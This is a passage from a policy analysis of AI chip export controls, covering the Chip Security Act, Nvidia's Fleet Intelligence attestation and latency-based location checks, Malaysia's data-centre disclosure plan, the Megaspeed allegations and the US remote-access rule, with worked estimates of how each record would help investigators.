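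Other evidence supports his basic point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand for global-scale validation before the law takes effect, since nobody is likely to deploy the technology at that scale until the law requires it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its own software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement makes it hard to argue that the company cannot locate chips at all.

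That doesn't show whether tracking works against an owner who tries to defeat it. Both accounts of what Nvidia said could be true if its representatives told Foster that they could locate honest customers' chips and told other offices that smugglers could fool the system. The industry's objection is a reasonable argument for testing the technology against a determined cheat, but a much weaker one for doing nothing until the tests are done, because a system that only some smugglers can fool would still make smuggling harder.

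It would also be useful to know when a chip stops responding, even if nobody can tell where it went. Suppose a million exported chips send regular location signals and 5% fail each year, which is CNAS's rough estimate for heavily used chips. Failures alone would then silence about 50,000 chips a year, or around 2,900 in any three weeks. The $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case probably held 10,000 to 20,000 chips. If those chips had already been sending signals and had all gone silent within three weeks, the increase would have been obvious, especially since they all belonged to one customer. The loss of 16 chips would not stand out from ordinary failures.

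New chips are harder to monitor because smugglers can ship them elsewhere before anyone switches them on. The department would need to set a deadline for the first signal and follow up on chips that missed it. Some of these chips would belong to honest buyers whose data centres were behind schedule.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that location signals would also cost less than the alternatives, according to Infobae's account of MIT Technology Review's reporting. That would make it harder to justify relying on audits alone, which the later versions of the bill would allow.

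Rehman mainly criticizes the bill for calling the audits "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A predictable date gives the owner time to move things. The Supermicro case supports this criticism, because the defendants allegedly prepared before the Commerce Department's inspection, so they must have known it was coming. The bill's wording still allows surprise visits, though, and the department could require them in its regulations. CNAS's proposal to pick chips at random and give owners a short deadline would count as an inventory check under almost any reading of the bill.

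Surprise visits would work best if the machines carried an identifier that is harder to falsify than a printed label. Otherwise, an inspector might find the right number of machines with the right labels and still not know whether they were the ones the government approved.

### Status in December 2026

The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. In November, lawmakers circulated revised texts of several chip bills for inclusion in a final package. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

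On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defence package. His was the last approval negotiators needed, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, whose sources said the bills had changed little. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and the package still had to pass. The Act is therefore likely, but not certain, to become law. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill from that year's defence package.

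Eastland describes the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If she is right, companies might still be able to comply without location signals. She does not cover the record-keeping clause, so it is unclear whether the optional register has survived.

If the Act became law on 31 December 2026 with the deadlines in the June amendment, the Commerce Department would have until 29 July 2027 to tell Congress which checks it planned to use, and until 27 September to propose regulations. The checks would be due by the end of 2027. The department could waive them if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Before doing so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

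## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and how a chip is identified

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that could supply much of the record described in the Chip Security Act's optional clause. It lists a customer's Nvidia chips, monitors their condition and, for the newest ones, checks that they are genuine. Some foreign cloud companies will have to use it under Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026. But Nvidia designed the service to help customers look after their own machines, so much of it depends on those customers telling the truth.

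### What the software reports

The customer installs a small monitoring program on each server. According to Nvidia's technical post of 11 May 2026, the program collects data about the server and its chips and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The data include power use, temperature, memory errors, how busy each chip is, and the versions of its driver and firmware. The program cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check what it sends. The program collects only data about the machine, so the record would not show what anyone had asked a model to do.

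Some of these data could still help an investigator. Hugging Face's investigators found an OpenAI server's hostname, the name it uses on a network. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a search by hostname, which could find the server, the serial numbers of its chips and a history of how busy they were. In the Norwegian example, chips that were idle all night could not have run the model behind the break-in. Evidence that chips were busy would prove much less, because the cloud company's other customers were probably using their chips too.

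The monitoring program does not enrol servers without Nvidia chips. AI agents often run commands on such servers, so the hostname in a victim's logs might not be in the inventory.

The history also has to be kept until someone asks for it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which would have easily covered the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI telling Services Australia about it. But customers can change the period, and one with something to hide might shorten it.

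### Who has to install it

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in and stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The new requirement applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to an Nvidia statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia will also continue to inspect chips at customers' sites.

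It is not yet clear when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia could refuse to sell that company more chips, which would probably persuade most Nvidia customers to comply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install the tool if it helped get sales approved. A company that already has all the chips it needs would have less reason to agree.

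Nvidia puts the service's current coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about as many as Nvidia (2025) plans to supply for Solstice, a single US government supercomputer. Compared with the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, the coverage is:

100,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.5% of all AI chips

100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1% of Nvidia's

The real shares are probably lower, because Nvidia has sold many more chips since then. The requirement will raise them, but nobody has published an estimate of how many chips foreign neoclouds own. As Nvidia describes it, the requirement does not apply to American cloud companies, which supply most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It also leaves out foreign universities and companies that own the chips they use, and the service covers only Nvidia's AI chips.

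The service does less for older chips. In May it supported Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A later version added Ampere and Ada Lovelace, which include the A100 and the L40. But Nvidia's May post limits attestation, the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine, to Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The cloud company in the Norwegian example would probably count as a foreign neocloud and have to install the program. Its 4,000 H100s would then appear in the inventory, but without cryptographic proof that they were genuine.

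### Labels, stored numbers and secret keys

A printed serial number is the weakest kind of identifier, but an inspector can read it with the power off and compare it with a delivery note. The server maker can also look it up. After Bloomberg found Blackwell servers at a data centre in Shanghai, Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte presumably traced them through its sales records. Those records would end with the Malaysian customer, so investigators would have to trace any later sales another way. People can also remove or replace labels, and the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly falsified them to get past an inspection.

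Software can read a number stored in a chip's firmware, so a data centre can report on thousands of chips without anyone opening a server. But the operator controls the server that does the reporting, so the list is only as reliable as the operator. Even honest operators can send wrong numbers. An early version of Fleet Intelligence showed duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 chips, possibly because two of them share a circuit board. Nvidia fixed this, but a register that had already imported the duplicates might have counted two chips as one.

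A secret key is much harder to fake than a serial number, which someone can copy onto a second chip so that the two look the same in a list. The manufacturer puts the key into the chip at the factory, and it never leaves the chip. The chip signs messages with the key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures. A second chip with a copy of the public key still cannot produce those signatures.

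### Attestation, step by step

Nvidia's May post describes most of the procedure, and Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the monitoring program, shows that the program also contacts Nvidia for a "nonce", a random number for one-time use. Put together, a check works roughly like this:

1. Nvidia's service issues a fresh random number as a challenge.
2. The chip measures its own firmware and settings. The measurements are short digital fingerprints, which change if the firmware changes.
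3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key.
4. The monitoring program sends the result to Nvidia's verification service, along with a certificate in which Nvidia vouches for the chip's public key.
5. The verification service checks the certificate and the signature, compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

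In symbols, the chip and the service do the following:

signature = sign(secret key, random number + measurements)

valid or invalid = verify(public key, random number + measurements, signature)

The chip signs the random number along with its measurements so that an operator cannot save one good reply, sell the chip and send the same reply the next day. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily, and customers can also run it on demand.

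A pass shows that a chip with a genuine Nvidia key replied to a recent challenge and was running firmware that Nvidia recognises. It does not show who was renting the chip or what they were using it for. If the 16 chips in the Norwegian example had been Blackwells, they would probably have passed on the night of the break-in, since the customer had rented them in the ordinary way and had no need to tamper with them.

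Attestation would help much more with an inspection like the one in the Supermicro case. An inspector who finds the right number of servers with the right labels could ask for each chip to be switched on and challenged, then compare its public key with a list from the factory. A substitute chip would fail this check even if its server had a false label. The inspector would need time and electricity, though, and the check would not work on servers still in their boxes.

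All of this depends on the key staying secret, and there is little evidence that it would stay secret from a determined owner. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the protected parts of commercial processors, often with physical access to the machine. Companies that buy exported chips have that access for years, which supports Convergence Analysis's doubts about security features on AI chips. Nvidia's May post describes the check as proof that nobody has tampered with a chip, but reports no independent test of that claim.

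The effort an attack takes matters as much as whether the attack is possible. If defeating the check takes a specialist several days per chip, it will seriously hinder a smuggler with 50,000 chips but not someone who wants 16. If one successful attack works on every chip of the same model, attestation fails against both. The register's operator could therefore rely on attestation as good evidence about ordinary companies, but should not treat a pass as conclusive when a foreign government might have helped the owner.

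### Where the location comes from

Nvidia promises in its statement that customers can verify where their chips are, but its manuals mainly describe a location that the customer types in. When enrolling a server, the customer can assign it to a "compute zone". The older user guide lists data centres, states and countries as possible zones. Assigning a zone is optional, and according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a server without one appears as "Unassigned". None of these manuals describes a check that the server is in its assigned zone.

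The software also seems to have a more independent way to locate chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which summarises the report, this is about as accurate as using an internet address. An internet address usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. TecnoAndroid (2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations during audits, so a BIS auditor might see the timing estimate, the customer's own entry or both.

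Customers can also download an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since, but it does not verify the zone the customer entered.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Timing works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A checking server sends a challenge, waits for the reply and measures the round trip, which covers the distance twice:

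greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the checking server. The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore and three cities about 900, 1,400 and 3,800 kilometres away.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance | Jakarta | Bangkok | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
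| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The chip is usually closer than the greatest distance the reply time allows, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delays. An owner can slow a reply down but cannot make light travel faster, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply is only weak evidence of where the chip is. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 60 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy or the traffic takes a long detour, and a chip in Shanghai could take the same time. The checker should therefore repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

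Timing an unsigned reply measures the distance to whichever machine replied. If the chip has to sign a fresh challenge, the reply must come from something that holds the chip's key. But signing takes time, which adds to the greatest possible distance unless the checker knows the signing time well enough to subtract it. A signing time of 20 milliseconds, for example, would add 2,000 kilometres. Fleet Intelligence does not offer signed replies for the H100s in the Norwegian example.

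Several checking servers can narrow the area. If a server in Oslo receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres, but it could be in Gothenburg, Sweden, about 250 kilometres away. If a second server in Bergen also receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Gothenburg, which is roughly 480 kilometres from Bergen. The police would then know that the chip was probably in southern Norway.

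Timing alone could hardly narrow the location down to a building. Each kilometre adds a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, a difference easily obscured by ordinary network variation. More checking servers would help only a little. To find the address within a region, the investigator would still need the zone entry, a site register or the owner's cooperation.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to working prototypes on H100s, but Nvidia's May post and manuals do not give error rates for its own system. A convincing trial would report how often the system puts an honest customer's chip in the wrong country and how often it accepts a false location from an owner trying to deceive it. The accuracy Reuters reported mainly concerns the first kind of error.

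### Silence, false alarms and repairs

A chip can also fail to reply. Fleet Intelligence shows when each server was "last seen", which is the time of its latest signal or, if the server has gone offline, the time the service first detected this. Most failures to reply probably have innocent causes. Nvidia's *Architecture*, another manual, warns that data about the chips can become incomplete when a supporting program is unavailable. Early versions of the monitoring program sometimes sent no data because a driver had frozen or the software could not detect one of the chips in a server.

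It would help an investigator to know whether a chip gave a wrong reply, could not complete the check or sent nothing. Nvidia has added a separate error for when a chip cannot complete the check because a communication protocol is unavailable. That error is best treated as a technical problem unless other evidence suggests otherwise. A wrong reply is more suspicious, but it may also have an innocent explanation. Nvidia intends the check to confirm that firmware is up to date as well as genuine, so a customer who skipped an update might fail it.

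Even a rare error causes many false alarms in a large register. Suppose, for illustration, that a daily check wrongly fails one chip in 1,000. A service covering 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms a day, and one covering 10 million would produce 10,000. Checking again an hour later would clear most failures caused by brief network faults, but a badly configured server would keep failing until someone fixed it.

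Silence can still be useful evidence, as a second invented example shows. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 is diverted each month and that 90% of diverted chips stop reporting. Suppose also that 5% of the other chips fail each year, as in CNAS's rough estimate, so that about 0.42% of them go silent in a given month. The chance that a silent chip has been diverted is then:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0042) = 0.18

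The silence has raised the chance of diversion from 0.1% to about 18%. That is far too low to justify punishing anyone, but high enough to justify asking the owner to produce the broken chip. The check is therefore useful mainly because it helps the register's keeper decide whom to ask. If 95% of honest owners can produce the chip and only 5% of dishonest ones can, failure to produce it raises the chance of diversion to about 80%.

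The time at which chips stop reporting may be even more revealing after an incident. If 16 chips that one customer was renting stopped reporting an hour after news of an attack, an investigator would want to see that customer's contract. The timing could still be a coincidence, and it would not identify a customer hiding behind a shell company. But it could support an urgent order to preserve the provider's logs, which may be the only other evidence.

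The operator can also withdraw a server from the service, for instance before scrapping it, after which the server sends no more data. Customers can have the service remove servers automatically after a period offline. Nvidia keeps a list of these automatic removals, and the removed servers still appear in inventory reports. This design is sensible for investigators as well as customers, because a register that deleted a chip's entry when the chip disappeared would lose the entries most worth investigating.

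Repairs cause a different problem because a server's identifiers belong to different parts. Nvidia's manual lists a machine ID, which normally belongs to the operating system, and a system UUID, a long identifying number that normally belongs to the server's main board. The table shows what usually happens to each identifier when a technician replaces something.

| Identifier | After reinstalling the operating system | After replacing the main board | After replacing the AI chip |
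|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ID | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| System UUID | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| AI chip's serial number | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| AI chip's secret key | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

If a register tracked servers by machine ID, a server would no longer match its entry after someone reinstalled the software, even though its chips had not moved. Tracking each chip's key avoids this, and would also show when a chip had moved to a different server. But the register's keeper would still need to learn about replacements. At CNAS's failure rate, the Norwegian company would have about 200 failures a year among its 4,000 H100s, or roughly four a week. Some of the failed chips would go to a repair workshop abroad, where a location check would show them in the wrong country for a legitimate reason. Others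 would never return. The owner would need to report each replacement with the old and new numbers, the date and what happened to the broken chip.

### Nvidia as the record-keeper

Nvidia can impose this system much faster than a government could, because it can make the tool a condition of sale in any country without a treaty or legislation. A US reporting rule might not reach a sale between two foreign companies, but Nvidia can ask both companies to enrol their servers if they want more chips. Nvidia also has more relevant experience than BIS, since it already runs hundreds of thousands of chips for its own cloud service.

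That cloud service also gives Nvidia a conflict of interest, because it would receive detailed data on how busy the chips are at customers that also compete with it. Foreign companies may object to sharing this data more than to sharing a list of serial numbers. TecnoAndroid notes that the announcement leaves European cloud companies with questions about what data they would have to send and what records an audit would require.

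Investigators have a more direct reason for concern, because Nvidia earns money from the companies it would be monitoring. A customer that diverts chips may also be a large buyer. The reported shortfall in Nvidia's disclosures about Megaspeed shows why a government would want to check the figures itself, though it does not prove that Nvidia hid anything. Nvidia could also loosen the requirement later, just as it made a voluntary tool compulsory within a year. A law could set how long the data must be kept, who may see them and the penalty for falsifying them.

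Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to answer BIS's auditors, and its announcement does not mention giving BIS continuous access. The Portuguese police would have even less access. They could ask the cloud company in Norway for its own data, or ask Nvidia in California, though that might require an American court order. Asking the cloud company is probably quicker if it is honest, but Nvidia's copy would be useful if it is not, because the cloud company may not be able to alter what it has already sent. That depends on Nvidia keeping its own copy after a customer shortens the retention period, and the user guide does not explain whether it does.

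A government could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by checking the signatures itself. Attestation can already involve more than one organisation, as in a combined check Intel describes, where its own service verifies the server's processor and Nvidia's verifies the AI chip. A public agency could in principle run its own verifier for the AI chip, using Nvidia's certificates and list of approved firmware. The agency would then know first-hand which chips had replied and when, but it would still have to trust Nvidia to issue certificates only for genuine chips. It would also need a record of sales and transfers to identify each chip's owner, because a public key identifies only the chip.

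## Malaysia's disclosure plan and the US remote-access rule

A register that correctly names a chip's owner and building may not identify the tenant using it. In November 2026 two governments acted on different parts of this problem. Malaysia announced that data centres would have to disclose their hardware. The United States restricted how much computing power foreign data centres could provide to companies from China and some other countries. Both moves came amid allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

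### What Malaysia plans to collect

On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning to build data centres would have to disclose who operates each site, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). GPUs (graphics processing units) are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. Data centres would also have to report their electricity use, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting a data-centre bill and expects to present it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

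It is not yet clear whether existing data centres would have to report. Reuters describes disclosures by companies that want to build, while The Straits Times describes a duty on data centres in general. In November, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were in operation (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*), so a law that covered only new sites would miss nearly half of the approved projects. Even if the law covered all 117, an official could phone every operator in a day or two.

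Johari later clarified that data centres would have to declare only the GPUs that US export controls cover. That should include the Nvidia chips involved in the current allegations, but it would leave out less powerful chips, which can still run many AI models.

He also admitted that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with those customers. He added that colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power.

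A colocation landlord knows the tenant's name, how much power the tenant uses and who enters the building. It normally has no reason to log in to the tenant's machines, and the names of the tenant's customers are in the tenant's billing system. If the new law requires only landlords to answer questions, many of them will be able to answer honestly without naming any users.

### Checking chip numbers against electricity use

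Malaysia hopes to use electricity figures to spot chip smuggling. The same cross-check could have raised questions about the buyer in the Supermicro case. In *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Tom's Hardware sees merit in the idea but objects that chips' actual power use varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

The variation is large enough to matter. One can estimate the number of chips from the electricity meter like this:

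number of chips = average power ÷ (full-load power per chip × average load)

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network equipment and the cooling. Suppose a tenant uses 12 megawatts on average over a month, each chip needs between 1 and 2 kilowatts at full load depending on the model, and the average load is between 50% and 90%. These values are assumed, although 1 kilowatt matches Epoch AI's estimate for an H100.

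| Full-load power per chip | Chips if average load is 50% | Chips if average load is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 24,000 | 13,300 |
| 2 kilowatts | 12,000 | 6,700 |

The same meter reading could come from between 6,700 and 24,000 chips. If officials knew every chip was a 1-kilowatt model, the range would narrow to 13,300 to 24,000. The law should therefore require data centres to disclose the chip model as well as the number of chips, which would cost them very little.

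Suppose the tenant has declared 15,000 of these 1-kilowatt chips. If it has secretly sold 1,500, it can still use 12 megawatts by running the other 13,500 at 89% load. If it has sold 10,000, the remaining 5,000 can use at most 5 megawatts, and the shortfall is obvious. The check therefore detects only large diversions. A careful smuggler could also make up the missing power use by running older, undeclared chips.

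Physical inspections would give a much better count, and the electricity figures could help officials decide where to inspect first. Neither would help much against a small attacker. The 16 chips in the Norwegian example would use about 16 kilowatts, or 0.13% of this tenant's electricity, and the meter reading would be the same whoever was renting them.

### What each record showed about Megaspeed

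Megaspeed rents out AI chips through subsidiaries, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. On 23 November, the US government added both companies and five others to its Entity List, citing the risk of diversion. The listing bars them from acquiring AI chips and other sensitive technology without a US licence. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

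According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and says its founder left in August 2025. The Entity List additions also include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

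The allegations are still unproven, but the affair is a useful test of different records because officials and journalists have already tried using several of them.

AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia, which did not require a permit. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send high-performance US chips out of Malaysia. The trade ministry and customs are now checking whether any of the companies' chips left the country. Import records alone could show that chips arrived but not whether they later left, and the reliability of export records depends on how accurately exporters describe their goods. Johari initially told reporters that he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for its own use in data centres.

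Site visits confirmed even less. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry called the visits routine industry monitoring and denied that they cleared the company. An inspector who counts servers can show that they were there that day, but would also need the tenant's customer list and logs to find out who was using them.

Company filings helped establish ownership. Tan reports that Malaysian filings name Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent company. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) found that Megaspeed's financial statements for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. An investigator who knew one subsidiary's name could use these filings to find the others, but the filings do not list the people who rent the chips.

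Internal contracts revealed the most. Reuters obtained records of 110 agreements and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it overstates the actual business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest ones, and some of the numbers match in a revealing way:

- Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Apex had an agreement for 2,248 "computing modules".
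- Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules. An Apex agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, which is exactly 180 petaflops for each of 249 modules.

A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The GB300 modules cost more than $3 million each, which suggests that they are full racks of 72 chips. If so, 180 petaflops per rack is 2.5 per chip, close to the 2.3 that a GB200 reaches with 16-bit numbers. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Speedmatrix probably ordered these machines to serve Apex.

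The contracts don't identify the users, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licences. Apex could have used the chips for Alibaba's own work or rented them to others. According to Tan, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If so, YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix the tenant and part of Alibaba the customer. Malaysia's planned disclosures would probably include YTL and might include Speedmatrix, but would leave out Alibaba unless the ministry also collected customer records.

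Electricity use would not have settled the matter either. Speedmatrix's largest orders with one supplier come to 6,516 Hopper servers and 249 GB300 modules. The servers cost about $244,000 each, which suggests that each probably contains eight chips. That would make roughly 70,000 chips in total, including those in the modules. Under the assumptions above, the chips would need 70 to 140 megawatts at full load. The contracts include 96 megawatts of capacity at YTL and a proposal for another 100 megawatts elsewhere, so on paper Speedmatrix had arranged enough power for the chips it had ordered. An honest company would be expected to do this, but a company that planned to divert some of its chips could have signed the same leases.

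Following the US listing, Malaysia's investment authority is advising data centres not to host the listed companies. DayOne, a data-centre operator, is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease on 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Eviction may be an effective penalty, but a tenant that leaves can take its servers and logs with it. After an incident, investigators should therefore seek an order to preserve evidence before a government tells the landlord to end the lease.

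### Licences and customer checks under the US rule

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips before November 2026, but many in the industry believed they could rent them in other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals.

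Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or one of about 20 other places that the United States restricts. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out for certain.

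This threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. At 1,000 watts per chip, the H100s would use about 0.76 megawatts. The 2024 cluster threshold was roughly 70 to 130 times as high, depending on the precision. The Apex agreement for 44,820 petaflops would far exceed the new threshold. If it covered 249 GB300 racks, they would have about 968 million TPP, or 80 times the threshold.

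BIS counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two such sites. But the customer could try renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. It is unclear whether BIS would count those sites as linked if the customer made them work together.

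The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. A data centre that was already providing such services has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

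The customer checks are the most useful part for an investigator. To show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and keep records of it. These checks should establish whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. A data centre that wants more chips has good reason to provide this information. If it refuses or cannot provide enough, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

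The checks can reach beyond the direct customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also applies when a data centre rents to a company elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. This improves on a form that asks only for the tenant's name. An earlier, narrower BIS rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required recipients of chips licensed for China to screen for unauthorised remote users.

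A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to The National Law Review (2026), each report must include:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
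- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, export category and TPP
- the quantity and date

These reports are the kind of flow record that the earlier proposals recommend, but they cover only exempt shipments to five countries. They do not have to include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that 2,000 H200s had gone to a particular American company's site in Johor but could not use the report to identify one of them in a seized server. The reports could also leave out tenants, for the same reason that the Chip Security Act's optional record could.

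### Doubts about the legal authority

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this. Its authority covers exports of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a chip over the internet receives only computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing power "would not be subject to" its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it more authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. A company challenging the rule would probably argue that BIS supported the bill because it lacked the power.

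BIS can reasonably defend part of the rule, because deciding which data centres may receive American chips is ordinary export control, and BIS may consider how those data centres will use them. Its case is harder to make for chips that left the United States years ago and have not moved since. BIS argues that a new use counts as a transfer, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would violate by continuing without a licence.

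The rule also reinterprets a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" in China. BIS now argues that the restriction has always covered data centres where a Chinese user had more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the restriction, read this way, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Many companies relied on the older guidance, so they are unlikely to volunteer their customer records for past years, which investigators could need.

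If a court rejected BIS's claims about existing chips, the checks on new sales could probably continue. A cloud company would still have to provide information when it ordered chips, but one that needed no more chips would have little reason to. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may change it.

### What the records would offer after an incident

The easiest case is one in which the tenant itself caused the incident. Suppose an AI agent run by a company like Speedmatrix attacks a hospital, and technicians trace the traffic to a building in Johor. With Malaysia's planned disclosures, officials could find the operator at once, and the operator could tell them which tenant was using that part of the building. The customer checks could also identify the tenant's parent company. Police would then have a company to question, though they would still need logs to prove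 which machines had run the agent.

An incident caused by a tenant's customer, as in the Norwegian example, is harder. The US rule would give the cloud company's supplier a reason to ask about the company's customers, but mainly whether they have links to China or the other listed countries. If the shell company behind the break-in belonged to a criminal in Portugal, the cloud company could truthfully report that this customer had no such links. The 16 chips would also be only 2% of the threshold, so even a customer with Chinese owners would not trigger the licence requirement unless the cloud company had other such customers.

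Depending on how the cloud company does the check, it might still produce useful records, such as a copy of the shell company's registration or the name of a director. A supplier might accept a short statement that the cloud company screens its customers, or it might ask for a list of names and owners. Only the list would help the Portuguese police directly, and they could get it from the supplier if the cloud company had deleted its own copy.

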